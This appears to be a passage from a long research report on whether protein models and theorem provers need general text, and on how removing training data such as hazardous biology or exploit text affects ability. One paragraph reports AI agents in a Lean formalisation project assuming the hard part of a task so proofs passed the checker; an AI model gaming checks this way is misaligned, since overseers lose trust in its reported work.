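A fair test would take one protein model and train it further with and without text. ProtST, from 2023, comes fairly close. It trained existing protein models, including the 650-million-parameter ESM2, on about half a million proteins paired with descriptions of their function. The resulting models were the same size as the originals and beat them on a range of tests, including some on the effects of mutations. But they had received extra training, and the descriptions stated the proteins' function outright, so a simple list of function labels might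 have helped just as much. ProtST also processed the descriptions with PubMedBERT, which had trained only on biomedical abstracts, so whatever the text contributed didn't require general data.

A more recent comparison seems to strongly favour general models. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) introduces a trillion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Laboratory that uses about 22 billion parameters for each token. The developers trained it on general and scientific data, then compared it with Biology-Instruction, a specialist model trained on the same underlying biological dataset. The general model scored 78.14 at predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces, while the specialist scored 2.57. Across all 21 tasks, the general model averaged 52.45 and the specialist 39.24.

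The developers attribute the advantage to Intern-S1-Pro's larger size and stronger general reasoning, but they changed both at once. They also rewrote the biological data in more fluent language. Elsewhere they describe using a strong model to add reasoning steps to scientific answers that had been only a number or a conclusion. If they did this with the biological data too, the two models' training data differed in much more than style. The specialist is also a language model that answers questions in English, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained without text would perform.

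The fluorescence result in particular is weak evidence about the effect of general knowledge. The specialist's score of 2.57 suggests that it hardly learned the task, which much smaller models trained only on sequences have been able to do for years. That task and enzyme classification (72.70 against 19.79) account for nearly half of the total difference. Without them, the average lead shrinks from 13 points to 8. The specialist scored higher on four of the tasks, including sorting RNA into families (63.09 against 34.50).

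General models that hadn't trained specifically on this dataset did poorly on the same benchmark, with GPT-5.2 averaging 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0. Their general ability evidently didn't make up for the missing biological data. Intern-S1-Pro's developers warn that mixing scientific and general data can confuse a model's reasoning, and they put different instructions in front of the two kinds of examples to keep them apart.

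### When the task itself requires text

A model has to learn some language to describe what a protein does, follow a written request or plan an experiment. For restricted training, the question is whether scientific text alone is enough to teach it.

Programs have long predicted protein function by choosing from a fixed list of labels. Such programs need no prose, but they can't express anything that isn't on the list, such as an unusual binding partner. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026) had a language model write the description instead. They took about 73,000 proteins whose functions expert curators had described, and fine-tuned a general model with roughly 3 billion parameters on most of them. The model received only the amino-acid sequence, written as spaced letters, and had to name the organism and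 describe the protein's function. Another language model judged the results. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko conclude that the descriptions were useful for a substantial subset of proteins but not yet reliable enough for practical use.

The researchers' model had already learned English from general pretraining. They didn't test this, but a model trained only on papers and curators' descriptions might write equally well, since the descriptions are short and follow a standard style.

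The same gap exists in the evidence for most models that combine text with biological or chemical data. NatureLM handles small molecules, proteins, DNA, RNA and materials in one model. TxGemma predicts the properties of possible drugs, C2S-Scale represents a cell as a list of its most active genes, and ether0 reasons in English about molecules. The main comparisons were with systems of other sizes and designs, which can show that a combined model is useful but not how much of its ability came from general text.

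Seo and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with TheBioCollection, the dataset of biological records written out in English. They started from a general model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, whose pretraining had included no biological collection. They took a version from just before annealing, the last stage of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls. They annealed one copy on general and scientific text, and another on the same text plus TheBioCollection. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

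| Tasks | Before annealing | Text only | Text and TheBioCollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 0.223 | 0.410 | 0.513 |
| Proteins | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.407 |
| Genomic sequences | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Cells and pathways | 0.335 | 0.625 | 0.609 |
| Questions that link several fields | 0.313 | 0.493 | 0.507 |
| **Overall** | **0.223** | **0.385** | **0.499** |

Text alone provided 59 percent of the improvement, and adding TheBioCollection provided the rest. The biological records helped most with tasks that papers rarely describe explicitly, such as finding the exact position of a regulatory element in DNA. They made almost no difference to questions that link several fields, which papers often discuss directly. They lowered the score from 0.624 to 0.498 on predicting how cells respond when a gene is switched off. Seo and colleagues attribute this drop to the small amount of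 cell data in the collection.

The text-only model also scored higher than the combined model at designing proteins from descriptions of their function (0.586 versus 0.522). This probably doesn't mean that its designs were better, because it often produced degenerate sequences. It scored only 0.54 for avoiding them, compared with 0.93 for the combined model.

These results show that text alone was not enough, but not how much of it was necessary, because Seo and colleagues never trained a model on TheBioCollection without the accompanying text. The collection might have covered much of what the text taught, in which case leaving the text out would hurt performance less than the 59 percent suggests. The text also mixed ordinary web pages with about 54 billion tokens of biomedical papers, which the mildest restriction would allow. Many test questions have the same format as TheBioCollection's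 training exercises, which favours the combined model, although Seo and colleagues kept the tested proteins and molecules out of the training data.

Adding the biological data only slightly lowered the model's average score across five tests of general language ability, from 69.9 to 69.0. A developer who wants both kinds of ability seems to face little trade-off, so there is little commercial reason to remove the general text.

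### Can a model reason in amino acids?

Language models solve hard problems partly by writing out intermediate steps. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, argue that an ordinary protein model can't do this because its vocabulary is too limited. They define a language's expressiveness as the set of meanings that its valid sequences can convey. A model writing in English can write "I made a mistake" or record a partial result. A model that can write only the 20 amino acids can do neither, even if its internal activity contains the information, because every token it writes becomes part of the answer.

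Their remedy was to add one token that marks the previous amino acid as doubtful. They tested it on peptide sequencing, in which an instrument breaks up a short protein and measures the fragments, and the model has to work out the order of the amino acids. The training method was simple:

1. Take a correct sequence and replace one amino acid with a wrong one, either chosen at random or copied from later in the sequence.
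2. Insert the new token after the mistake, followed by the correct amino acid.
3. Train the model to predict the new token and the correction, but not the mistake itself.

The share of correct amino acids, averaged over nine species, rose from 71 to 79 percent when 90 percent of the training sequences contained such mistakes. For human peptides, the share of entirely correct sequences rose from 43 to 56 percent. The model never used the token when Zhang and colleagues added it only during fine-tuning.

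Self-correction can't explain most of this improvement. The best model used the new token in 4.5 percent of its answers, and only 12.7 percent of those uses fixed an error. If each of these answers used it once, the model corrected itself in about one answer in 175, far too few to raise accuracy on human peptides by 13 points. The rest probably comes from the altered training data. The mistakes changed from batch to batch, which made the sequences harder to memorise. Zhang and colleagues found that the model also overfitted less.

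The vocabulary argument is sound for a model limited to amino acids, but the extra vocabulary doesn't have to be English. The chess models of Shen and colleagues reasoned in chess notation. A protein model could have tokens for measured quantities, candidate structures or steps in a calculation, and a program could generate examples of how to use them. Designing such a notation for planning an experiment would be much harder, since a scientist has to weigh conflicting evidence, choose equipment and explain why one hypothesis deserves a test before another. Papers and laboratory protocols already describe this kind of reasoning in ordinary language. A developer who excluded them along with the general data would have to find another way to teach this reasoning.

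## Do theorem provers need informal reasoning?

Mathematics, unlike experimental biology, has formal languages in which people can write an entire argument and a program can check every step. A theorem prover that worked only in such a language might not need prose, and a geometry system came close to this in 2024. Most of the stronger provers since then have started from general language models, and many plan their proofs in ordinary mathematical English before writing any code.

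### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant that dates from 2013. Mathematicians formalise a proof by rewriting it as code that Lean can verify. They have adopted Lean more widely than any other proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

Here is an informal argument for a very short theorem. Suppose a equals b and b equals c. Then a equals c. Equality works in both directions, so c equals a.

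The same argument in Lean is:

```
theorem ends_equal (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a = b) (h2 : b = c) : c = a := by
  have h3 : a = c := h1.trans h2
  exact h3.symm
```

The first line declares a, b and c as natural numbers, names the two assumptions h1 and h2, and states the goal, c = a. The second line combines the assumptions into a new fact, h3. The third reverses h3 to get the goal.

Instructions like the last two lines are called tactics. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, each tactic changes the proof state, which lists the known facts and the goals not yet proved. When no goals remain, Lean converts the tactics into a complete proof, and a trusted core program called the kernel checks it.

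A model can attempt millions of proofs, and Lean can mark each one right or wrong without a human judge. This is a stricter test than most training on contest problems uses, which compares final answers, because a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. Partway through a proof, Lean also rejects any tactic that doesn't apply and, after a valid one, lists what is left to prove.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. The software around Lean's kernel can also fail. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that a common interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they check every proof again as separate code.

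### Geometry without prose

The best case for doing without prose is AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind described in *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*. It combines a symbolic engine with a small language model. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry, along with algebra on angles and ratios, until it can deduce nothing more. But it can't add anything to the diagram, and many olympiad proofs depend on an extra point. For example, marking the midpoint of an isosceles triangle's base helps to prove that the base angles are equal. The language model suggests such points.

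The model started from random weights and learned only from problems that a program had made:

1. The program draws a random diagram in a formal notation.
2. The symbolic engine deduces every fact it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, the program works backwards to find the steps and points that the proof needs.
4. If the proof needs a point that the fact itself doesn't mention, that point becomes something for the model to learn to suggest.

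This produced about 100 million problems, about 9 million of which needed an extra point. To solve a new problem, the engine deduces what it can, the model suggests an extra point, and the two repeat this until they reach the goal (*AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), while its symbolic engine alone solved 14. But the language model contributed less than this gap suggests. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) added an older algebraic method to a similar engine and solved 21 problems without a language model. Adding the same method to AlphaGeometry raised its total to 27.

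AlphaGeometry2 solved 84 percent of the IMO geometry problems of the past 25 years, compared with 54 percent for the original AlphaGeometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the improvement to a broader formal notation, a better engine, more synthetic data, a new search method and a language model with Gemini's architecture. The new notation could express 88 percent of the problems, up from 66 percent. If the system had kept solving the same share of the problems it could express, this change alone would have raised its score to about 72 percent.

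A model can use Gemini's architecture without being trained on Gemini's data. Chervonyi and colleagues trained two models of 3 billion parameters on an unlimited supply of machine-made geometry problems, one from scratch and one that had first learned from mathematical text. The second began with a lower loss, but both reached the same loss after about 200 billion tokens.

Geometry is unusually suited to this approach because a fixed set of rules can produce an endless supply of true and fairly interesting facts, and most of mathematics has no comparable way to generate them.

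### What pretraining did for GPT-f

OpenAI's GPT-f covered mathematics much more broadly. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained it on Metamath, a formal language in which every proof step substitutes expressions into a known theorem. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, for instance, the model can show that both sides equal a third expression, 4 + 1, which it has to come up with itself. A program can't easily find such expressions by mechanical search, so Polu and Sutskever tried a language model.

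"Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving" compared models trained from scratch on Metamath with models first trained on 260 billion tokens of web pages. Before training on Metamath, some of the second group were also trained on 16 billion more tokens, either of code from GitHub or of a mix of code, mathematics papers and questions from Math StackExchange. The table gives the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each model proved.

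| Training before Metamath | 160 million parameters (%) | 700 million parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 31.6 |
| Web pages | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Web pages, then code | 33.6 | 41.6 |
| Web pages, then the mathematical mix | 34.8 | 42.6 |

For the larger model, web pages added 8 points and the mathematical mix another 3. The mix was far more useful per token, since it added only about 6 percent to the pretraining. Polu and Sutskever conclude that mathematical data is better for pretraining than generic web text. But every model that trained on the mix had already trained on the web, so their results don't show whether a prover could learn from mathematical text alone.

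The formal data was also scarce. The dataset had about a billion tokens, and the models trained from scratch made about 18 passes over it. General text helps most when the target data is scarce, as Hernandez and colleagues later found with Python. The gain from web pages was more than twice as large for the bigger model, which also fits their results.

GPT-f was an early example of a prover improving with a checker's help. Polu and Sutskever ran it on the training theorems, labelled each intermediate goal by whether the search had proved it, and trained the model to predict these labels. The search could then focus on the more promising goals. After two rounds of this, along with training on newly found proofs, the larger model's score rose from 42.6 to 47.2 percent.

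### From an informal plan to a formal proof

GPT-f wrote formal steps directly, with no explanation in words. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), a person or a language model first drafted a proof in ordinary mathematical English. Codex turned the draft into a formal outline with gaps, and an older automated prover tried to fill them. On a set of contest problems, the automated prover solved 20.9 percent alone, 39.3 percent with outlines based on human drafts, and 38.9 percent with outlines based on drafts by the largest version of Minerva.

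Many later provers use some version of the following loop:

1. A general model writes an informal proof.
2. It turns the proof into a formal outline made of smaller statements, called lemmas. Each lemma has a placeholder where its proof should go.
3. A prover attempts each lemma many times, and Lean accepts or rejects every attempt.
4. If a lemma resists, a model reads Lean's error messages and repairs the attempt, splits the lemma further or changes the plan.
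5. Lean checks the assembled proof. During training, successful proofs become new training data.

For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the general model DeepSeek-V3 split problems into lemmas, and a prover with only 7 billion parameters worked on them, according to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). The developers used the results to train provers that can either write Lean code directly or reason in words first. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on MiniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate problems. A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

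| Parameters | Attempts per problem | Lean code only (%) | Reasoning first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| 7 billion | 32 | 68.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 1,024 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| 671 billion | 1 | 59.5 | 61.9 |
| 671 billion | 32 | 73.8 | 82.4 |
| 671 billion | 1,024 | 76.7 | 86.6 |

At both model sizes, 32 attempts with informal reasoning beat 1,024 without it. Reasoning makes each answer roughly ten times as long, so some of its advantage could come from extra computation, but the 1,024 shorter answers contain over three times as many tokens in total. Informal reasoning therefore seems to be a better use of computation than more attempts. Both versions had the same general pretraining, so the comparison covers only what the model writes when it answers.

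Adding a separate planner can also help. Kripner and Straka cite a MiniF2F score of 86.1 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2, which searches for a proof one tactic at a time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner, it scored 95.1 percent, failing on nearly two thirds fewer problems. But this also added a much stronger general model to the system, so planning may not explain all of the improvement.

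Kimina-Prover, another system from 2025, mixes informal reasoning with fragments of Lean in a single answer. Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, proves useful lemmas before the main theorem and revises its work using Lean's feedback. It solved 99.6 percent of MiniF2F, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best provers.

More recent systems often use general models with little or no special training in Lean. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes one built on Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. A separate informal prover writes detailed solutions in words, and another component checks them. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on a new set of olympiad-style problems. General models solved under 10 percent when they had to write a formal proof in one go. With informal outlines, smaller lemmas and repeated feedback from Lean, they solved 70 percent,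 compared with 48 percent for a specialised prover strong enough to win an olympiad gold medal. These figures are for the whole arrangement, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the informal outlines.

In nearly all these systems, a general model supplies the reasoning in words, but it writes mathematical prose like that in papers and textbooks, which the mildest restriction on training data would allow. The models that Hassid and colleagues trained from random weights could write such reasoning about contest problems, although they had learned it from solutions written by general models.

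### Provers trained on mathematics and code

AlphaProof is the strongest evidence that a prover can do without general pretraining or informal reasoning. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described it in *Nature*, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They pretrained its 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples of proof steps from Mathlib, the human-written Lean library. The network outputs only Lean tactics and estimates of how much work remains.

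Reinforcement learning needs many more problems than Mathlib offers, so a version of Gemini translated about 1 million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing about 80 million formal statements with multiple versions of each problem. Some translations were wrong, but they could still be useful exercises because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove each statement.

AlphaProof searches for proofs much as a chess program searches for moves. It proposes several tactics for a goal, runs them in Lean and explores the most promising results. Unlike in chess, one tactic can split a goal into several, and the proof is complete only when all of them are solved. AlphaProof then trains on its successful searches. For especially hard problems, it also trained for days on machine-made variations of the problem.

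At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, which together earned a silver-medal score. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A developer following the mildest restriction could use the same pretraining as AlphaProof, but its translated training problems depended on a general model.

Kripner and Straka built NanoProof, a much smaller system on the same plan. They trained it from random weights on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. For reinforcement learning they used about 97,000 theorem statements, most of them machine-translated from human-written problems. NanoProof solved 50.8 percent of MiniF2F, more than two earlier systems of its type, HyperTree Proof Search and ABEL, and used roughly 90 and 7 times less compute than they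 did, respectively.

Provers that start from general models score far higher than NanoProof, but they also take far more compute. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the base model for a prover like BFS-Prover takes about a thousand times as much compute as their whole NanoProof project. AlphaProof used over 10,000 times as much compute as NanoProof. We therefore can't infer much from NanoProof's score about how good a prover without general text could become. Kripner and Straka also didn't test NanoProof without its 10 billion tokens of text, so we can't tell how much even the mathematical prose contributed. Adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub brought no improvement.

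### The formalisations of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. They ran on a general-purpose internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and used no specialised prover. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 reproduced the proof with general tools. This took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

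In October the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the original proof is roughly 15,000 pages long and that dozens of agents wrote the Lean version, which has 43.1 million lines, in 24 days.

The models that did this work are less certain. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a changing mix of models that Axiom hasn't named. An earlier version of Axiom's prover used existing foundation models trained further with reinforcement learning on Lean, according to ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025). If the 2026 system still works this way, it also depends on general pretraining.

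Both projects started from human proofs. Anthropic's agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a researcher occasionally told them which parts to prioritise. Axiom's agents followed the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 715 papers and books among its sources, and the team gave the agents an initial plan drawn from this literature. The projects are therefore evidence about translating and repairing known arguments, not about finding new ones, although general models now do both.

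The repairs could be substantial, and at least one drew partly on other human work. Axiom's agents found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 paper by John Walter, so that part of the proof needed a different argument. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976 provided the key idea. The agents then proved a new result to complete the argument.

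The checker alone couldn't keep the work on track. Early in Axiom's project, agents sometimes assumed the difficult part of a task and proved the rest. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid given the assumption, and Axiom later had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on them. Anthropic's agents also struggled at first because they lost track of each other's work. They succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped the theorems still to prove and described each in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it.

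The Fermat agents also reasoned informally about what to prove. In one passage that Anthropic published, the model checks whether a claim about the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15 is true. It works out by hand that the point (5, 9) lies on the curve, since both sides equal 90. It then accepts a list of the curve's rational points because it recalls that the mathematician John Cremona established it. A recalled result does not count as a proof in Lean, but it helped the model decide that the claim was worth proving.

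### Three uses of human text

Human writing enters these systems as a source of problems, as a source of plans and as pretraining for the prover. A system can need one of these without needing the others:

| System | Problems | Plans | Pretraining of the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Made by a program | None | None |
| GPT-f | Human formal library | None | Web pages, then mathematics and code |
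| NanoProof | Human, mostly translated by machine | None | Mathematics and code |
| AlphaProof | Human, translated by Gemini | None | Mathematics and code |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Human, mostly translated by machine | Written by a general model | General text |
| Fermat project | A famous theorem | Published proof | General text |
| Axiom's classification | A famous theorem | Published proofs | Undisclosed, probably general text |

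Programs can produce endless formal problems, but most true statements are trivial or uninteresting. Human problems help direct a prover towards the kind of mathematics people care about. Polu and Sutskever's experiments suggest that machine-made problems work best as a supplement. When generated proofs of arithmetic and algebra made up about 1 percent of the training data, the larger GPT-f model's score rose from 40.3 to 42.6 percent. Raising their share to 5 percent made results worse, at least for models of this size. The mildest restriction would keep human problems, but the developer would need a translator that hadn't learned from general text. A ban on all human-generated data would leave only machine-made problems, which so far have worked best in geometry.

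Published proofs are also scientific writing, so the mildest restriction would keep them available as plans for formal proofs. Using them is difficult because a model has to understand an argument that skips steps, notice when it is wrong and decide how to divide it into lemmas. The models known to have done this at the scale of Fermat's Last Theorem had general pretraining, but papers and textbooks also contain a lot of this kind of reasoning.

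AlphaProof shows that pretraining a prover on mathematics and code is enough to reach olympiad level. GPT-f's gain from web pages is the only direct measurement here of what ordinary text adds, and it comes from small models with little formal data. An updated version of that experiment would train one model on mathematical and scientific text alone and another on a general mix, then have both plan proofs for the same formal prover.

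## How does the cost grow with the amount removed?

Few developers have trained a large model without any general text, but several have left out some human-written text, from one dangerous subject to most of the web. The narrowest removals have had no measurable effect on performance in unrelated subjects. Wider removals harm performance more when the model can't learn the same skills from the remaining text, and this seems to matter more than the number of tokens removed.

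### Removing one dangerous subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. To filter the data, they used a general model to list telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. They then removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in the final stage.

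The team tested the models with questions on harmless knowledge closely related to bioweapons. The unfiltered model answered about 50 percent correctly, where guessing would score 25 percent. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer option separately. The team observed no loss on 53 MMLU subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

The filter was also fairly crude. In the final stage, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them. The stricter version of the filter therefore removed a lot of harmless text, but it still did no visible damage outside biology.

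The filtered models could still answer questions on the removed subject if the prompt included a passage with the answer. They could still read a biology abstract and lacked only the facts. They relearned those facts slowly, resisting further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant text. A developer who removed too much science might therefore find it hard to repair the model with a little fine-tuning, though supplying documents in the prompt would help.

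In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They used a small language model to score each document for harmfulness, then trained pairs of models with and without the documents that scored above a threshold. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly.

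This is a weaker test, because even the unfiltered model had learned little about the subject. Anthropic describes the model only as medium-sized and doesn't give the share of text removed. But it did try different thresholds, and found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, the fields closest to the target. A filter for text about people would probably also harm neighbouring fields first, such as medicine and economics.

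Both teams kept the amount of training equal. O'Brien and colleagues did this by repeating a small part of the remaining text, and the Anthropic team drew replacements from a larger pool. Their results therefore show the effect of replacing text, which is milder than the effect of having less of it. Benchmarks can also miss small drops in performance. Roland and colleagues measured loss instead and found that their filtered models did slightly worse even on topics that remained in the training data.

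Some leading developers already filter this way. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data of an open model, according to Fortune (2025). But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' statements about filtering in 2025 and found that none had given precise details of how much they removed or how well the filter worked.

### A skill that survived the removal

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and programming interface, and promised to publish the full weights by 4 November so that anyone could download the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that earlier versions had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. To limit misuse, it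 removed both from the new model's training and kept the general coding material.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal doubled the failure rate, but the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over K3.

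Some of the remaining skill may come from text that Moonshot AI never removed. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so K3's original pretraining probably still contributes, including any security text it contained. The rest presumably comes from general programming ability. Relatively few documents contain knowledge of a particular virus, whereas almost any good code helps a model understand how programs work and fail.

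The effect of the removal on ordinary programming is unknown, because Maier gives no coding scores for the version trained with the data left in. The released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, so it was still competitive despite any loss.

### Dropping whole sources

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 data recipes. One recipe was Dolma 1.7, an open collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. Four others were Dolma 1.7 with something left out: Reddit posts, code, both code and mathematics, or a set of instruction-following exercises. The models had 4 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens, with three random seeds for each recipe.

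This would be a good way to measure what each source contributes, and Hamidieh and colleagues based some of their coefficients on these models. But *DataDecide* was designed to test whether small training runs can predict the best data for larger ones, and it doesn't list the score lost by dropping each source.

It does show how hard a small loss is to detect. For some recipes, 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed had scores with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests. With three runs per recipe, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is then

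2 · √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 1.6 points

Removing a source would have to lower the score on a given test by about 3 points before the effect could be clearly distinguished from chance. The ten main tests are also a poor measure of advanced scientific ability, because they cover common sense, general knowledge and school science.

Small experiments can also rank data mixes wrongly, so a restricted mix that does better at a small scale could do worse at a larger one, or the reverse. Magnusson and colleagues used 150-million-parameter models to predict which of two data recipes would be better at 1 billion parameters, and they were right about 80 percent of the time.

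Other experiments have found detectable effects, and their size depends heavily on which source is removed. Removing mathematics roughly halved the mathematics scores of Zhao and colleagues' smaller models, while removing web pages from Nguyen and colleagues' mix lowered scores by only a few points. Removing web pages is closer to restricted training, which would keep the mathematics and code.

### Training only on openly licensed text

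Copyright has led some researchers to leave out far more text than any safety filter removes. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for free reuse. Only a small fraction of web pages qualified. They also avoided text written by general models, because its legal status is unclear.

The two Comma models have 7 billion parameters each and were trained on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size and training compute. This comparison somewhat favors Comma, because the Llama models date from 2023 and developers have since become better at selecting data. The result still suggests that most of the web can be left out of a model's training data without reducing its ability much.

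Training on the Common Pile is a poor test of restricted training, however, because the dataset keeps nearly every kind of writing. Besides papers and code, it has novels, news, court decisions, parliamentary debates, chat logs, recipes and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. A model could learn a great deal about people from these.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared the Common Pile with three earlier collections of openly licensed text in controlled training runs. The Common Pile produced substantially better models than KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents. Its greater variety might have helped, but it also beat the other two collections, which are more varied than KL3M, so its advantage must come partly from something else, such as better filtering.

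### Only old text, or only technical text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date would lack much more of the human record. The Common Pile includes some suitable material, such as patents going back to 1782 and books published before 1929, but the results would be hard to apply to restricted training. Text from before 1929 has no computer programs and almost no molecular biology, so a low science score might reflect missing science rather than missing general text. The training data would also still include general writing such as novels. A more useful experiment would train two models on text from the same period, one on everything and the other only on scientific writing.

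Training on technical text alone is closer to the safety proposals, but the matched comparisons described earlier involve small models. PubMedBERT did no worse at biomedical labelling for training without general text, and Aryabumi and colleagues' code-only model lost world knowledge but not programming ability. Galactica was far larger, but Meta didn't train a matching model on general text for comparison.

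Hassid and colleagues' experiments with contest solutions suggest what happens in larger models when little or no general text is left. Full general pretraining added 16 points to their 14-billion-parameter model's score in competition mathematics, and 10 billion tokens of web text were enough to provide 13 of them. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the last small amount of general text.

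This pattern doesn't hold in programming, where the small amount of web text provided less than a third of the same model's gain and made their smallest model worse.

### Why cheap filtering doesn't make broad exclusion cheap

If removing 8 percent of the documents costs nothing measurable, it is tempting to conclude that removing 80 percent would cost little. The basic scaling law suggests otherwise. Suppose a developer removes a fraction f of the text that teaches a particular skill and replaces it with nothing relevant. The data term in the loss formula, B·D^(−β), then grows by a factor of

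(1 − f)^(−β)

With the value of β from Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.28, and the size of the data term for Chinchilla, this gives:

| Relevant text removed (%) | Growth of the data term | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.02 times | 0.004 |
| 50 | 1.21 times | 0.035 |
| 90 | 1.91 times | 0.15 |
| 99 | 3.63 times | 0.43 |

The harm is tiny when little data is removed, but it climbs steeply as more is removed. The numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to a whole corpus, not to separate skills.

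The effect on a skill depends mainly on how much of the text relevant to that skill is removed, which can differ greatly from the share removed from the whole corpus. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the text from which a model could learn certain facts about dangerous viruses, but only a small part of the text useful for learning to read, since the remaining 92 percent of the documents were just as useful for that. Moonshot's removal had a limited effect even on its target, probably because models could learn many of the same skills from the remaining code.

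A broad exclusion could remove nearly all the relevant text for many skills at once, leaving little to make up for the loss. Understanding vague requests is probably one of these skills, since conversation and fiction contain many more examples of it than papers do.

By the same reasoning, scientific skills might survive large removals. Papers and textbooks also contain explanations, arguments and ordinary grammar, and Galactica's results on non-scientific tasks suggest that such text teaches a good deal of general language ability. If it teaches scientific reasoning equally well, a developer could remove three quarters of a corpus like Olmo 3's and lose only a small part of the text relevant to scientific skills.

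### The curve so far

The experiments used different models and tests, so they can't be joined into a single line. They do suggest a rough shape:

| Text removed | Cost to scientific and technical ability | What these experiments don't cover |
|---|---|---|
| One subject, up to about 8 percent of documents | Too small to detect outside neighbouring fields | Filtering all of a frontier model's pretraining data |
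| One general source, such as web pages | A few points at most | Fiction, news or conversation removed separately |
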